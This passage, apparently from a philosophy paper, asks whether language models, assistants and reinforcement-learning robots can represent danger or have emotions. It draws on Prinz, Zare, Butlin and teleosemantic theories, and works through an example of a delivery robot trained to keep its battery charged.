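A state that tracks energy is more like hunger than fear. On Prinz's theory, a frightened animal perceives its body's preparation for danger, whereas a robot that senses its battery running down perceives the thing it needs to protect. To have something closer to fear, the robot would have to prepare for a threat, for example by speeding up its motors and switching off its camera, and have another state that registered these changes. If that state also had the function of detecting danger, Prinz would have little reason to deny that it was an embodied appraisal.

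Zare requires internal variables that affect whether the system can keep going, though they need not resemble mammalian physiology. A written report that the battery is nearly flat doesn't meet this condition, because the system can ignore it or a later sentence can contradict it, whereas a flat battery stops the robot whatever anyone writes. Zare allows that a loop made of text could qualify if it constrained the system in the same way.

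A language model arguably has one such variable already, because it has to stop when it reaches the limit on how much text it can process. Sofroniew and colleagues found that nearing this limit can activate the "desperate" vector. But people write desperately about deadlines too, so this reaction does not clearly pass Zare's other test, which requires that human concepts not fully explain it.

### Danger to whom?

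Danger is always danger to someone, so if nothing can go badly for a language model, nothing is dangerous to it. But a woman with a gas leak can be hurt, so a model could represent danger to her even if it has no interests of its own. The model's interests matter only if its state is supposed to represent danger to the model.

Textbooks on reinforcement learning often describe the reward as if it determined what is good for the system. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) takes these descriptions literally, for illustration. On this reading, an action in a given situation is good for the system if the reward is positive and bad if it is negative.

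This gives odd results. Suppose a robot gets −1 for each minute it spends with a low battery and 0 for every other minute, and someone always recharges it when it runs flat. The designers then add 2 to every reward. If each minute counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1, the total for every possible course of action rises by the same amount:

2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2/(1 − γ)

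The rewards still favour the same behaviour as before, yet a low battery, which used to be bad for the robot, is now supposed to be good for it. Designers could even make survival bad by giving the robot −1 every minute until its battery dies. If nobody recharges it, the best policy is then to run the battery flat as soon as possible. Designers choose what a reward measures, and that may have nothing to do with what is good for the robot.

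Rewards may still give a system goals. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) distinguishes goals from functions. A heart has a function but no goals, and Butlin says the same of a program that learns to label pictures from correct examples. The program's answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action does affect the next situation, and training can favour actions because of what they lead to.

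One method, Q-learning, estimates the total reward Q(s, a) that the system can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the system has received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the best action there. Suppose a robot has learned that docking with its charger is worth 1. Turning back towards the charger earns no reward, and its estimated value starts at 0. If γ is 0.9, the result is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the value of turning back goes up. The robot comes to turn back because doing so leads to charging. Butlin counts this robot as an agent with goals, and thinks it remains one after training stops. A second robot that learned to copy the first from examples might move in exactly the same way but would have no goals.

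Pretrained language models have no goals by this standard, because their predictions don't affect the text that comes next during training. It is less clear whether assistants have goals. If developers reward only single answers, the model's outputs affect its later inputs only if we count each word as an output. If developers train the model on longer tasks, where pressing a button changes the next screen, it can learn to do one thing for the sake of another.

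Having a goal does not seem to be enough for having interests. A program that learns to play Atari games has the goal of getting a high score, in Butlin's sense, but it is hard to believe that losing is bad for it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) doubts that there is a fact about which goals most systems have. A system's behaviour alone cannot show which goals it has, because any behaviour is optimal if every outcome has a reward of zero. Butlin can appeal to the rewards actually used in training, but then the system's goals depend on the people who chose those rewards.

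Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, say that when an engineer sets a system's reward, the system's standards are "borrowed, not generated". Adding a reward for curiosity doesn't help, since engineers choose that too. In animals, they trace rewards to the need to keep the body within certain limits, and those limits to evolution. But evolution could not begin until something could maintain and copy itself, so they think that an agent's own standards ultimately come from self-maintenance. Their simplest model is a virus-like system in which chemicals help to produce one another and form a shell that holds them together. When the shell breaks, the chemicals rebuild it. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also traces an agent's standards to its need to maintain itself, and objects that the criteria of success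 in reinforcement learning still come from outside.

An outside origin can't be the whole problem. Breeders gave sheepdogs an urge to herd because it suited farmers, but when someone shuts a sheepdog in a flat, the dog itself suffers. Hamidi and Deacon could reply that the dog, unlike the robot, also maintains itself. Their objection would then depend entirely on self-maintenance, which seems to come in degrees. A robot that finds its charger keeps itself running to some extent, even though it can't build or repair its own parts.

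A theory of content may not need to settle who has interests. Salt is bad for cars in the sense that it makes them rust, and a flat battery is bad for a robot in the same thin sense. If training strengthened a state because it helped the robot avoid running flat, the risk of running flat explains the robot's success much as danger explains the monkey's. This leaves open whether anyone should care about the robot for its own sake. Loss is harder to explain this way, because it depends on what a creature values, and a robot may value nothing.

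### A text model, an assistant and a robot

Suppose a delivery robot starts with random weights and learns by reinforcement to keep its battery charged. Cold rooms drain the battery, steep ramps use a lot of power, and closed doors can cut the robot off from its charger. The robot develops an internal state that appears in all these situations and makes it turn back, slow down or wait for help. The table shows how each theory's rule applies to this state, and to the "afraid" vector in a model that has only learned to predict text and in an assistant that developers have fine-tuned to protect its users, if training can confer functions.

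| Theory | Text-only model | Fine-tuned assistant | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prinz's 2004 theory | No emotion, though perhaps a concept of fear | No emotion, though perhaps a disembodied appraisal of danger to the user | An emotion only if the state registers how the robot prepares for threats |
| Millikan and Papineau | What makes its predictions succeed, such as that a character is afraid | Danger to the user, if the state helps to protect users | Danger of running flat |
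| Neander | Patterns in text | Patterns in text, unless something responds to danger as such | Cold, slopes and closed doors, unless something responds to the risk as such |
| Hutto | Not directed at danger, because the model is not alive | The same | Probably the same, though the robot partly maintains itself |
| Hufendiek | No affordances, because it has no body | The same | A harmful affordance, if a robot can be harmed |
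| Shargel and Prinz | Nothing, because no body becomes ready to act | The same | The actions that the state makes the robot ready to take |
| Scarantino | No goal of safety | Danger and the goal of the user's safety, if the state takes control | Danger and the goal of staying charged, if the state takes control |

The robot's state more plausibly represents a threat to the system itself than the assistant's does, even if the robot's designers calculate its reward from a battery gauge. A faulty gauge might give the robot undeserved rewards, but a robot with a flat battery can't do anything to earn more. Its training therefore depends partly on the real charge. The assistant's training has no such check, because the assistant keeps running whether or not its user escapes the gas.

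Zare would probably credit the robot with grounded emotional states, but not with an emotional character. On Zare's view, robots that regulate themselves in this way can have such states without remembering earlier episodes. This fits awkwardly with the demand that a system's states track its own history, unless the last few minutes of a draining battery count as history. A robot whose battery had once died on a ramp, and that still avoided that ramp, would meet the demand more clearly. For an emotional character, Zare would also require lasting values, a self-model, and a memory that changes how the robot evaluates ramps rather than just recording the event.

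Zare also denies that there is any fact for an emotion to be correct about. Zare holds that emotions can only be appropriate or inappropriate, which is a normative question. The robot is a counterexample, at least on the teleosemantic theories that give its state content, because the state misrepresents the robot's situation if it appears while the robot is fully charged and beside its charger. Zare's view is more plausible about degrees of emotion, since no plain fact determines how alarmed a robot with half its charge should be.

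The best candidate for recalibration would be the robot with a pretrained language model in control. Suppose developers reward the model for keeping the robot charged, and the model's "afraid" vector comes to appear in cold rooms. The vector already has a content from pretraining, and the reward now favours it because it helps the robot avoid running flat. If the robot also starts pleading with passers-by as a frightened character would, although pleading has never got it a charge, training has probably reused the old state. On Prinz's account of recalibration, the vector would then keep its old content and gain a new one, representing both that somebody is afraid and that the battery is about to run flat. When the robot is alone in a cold room, the first content would be true only if the robot itself was afraid.
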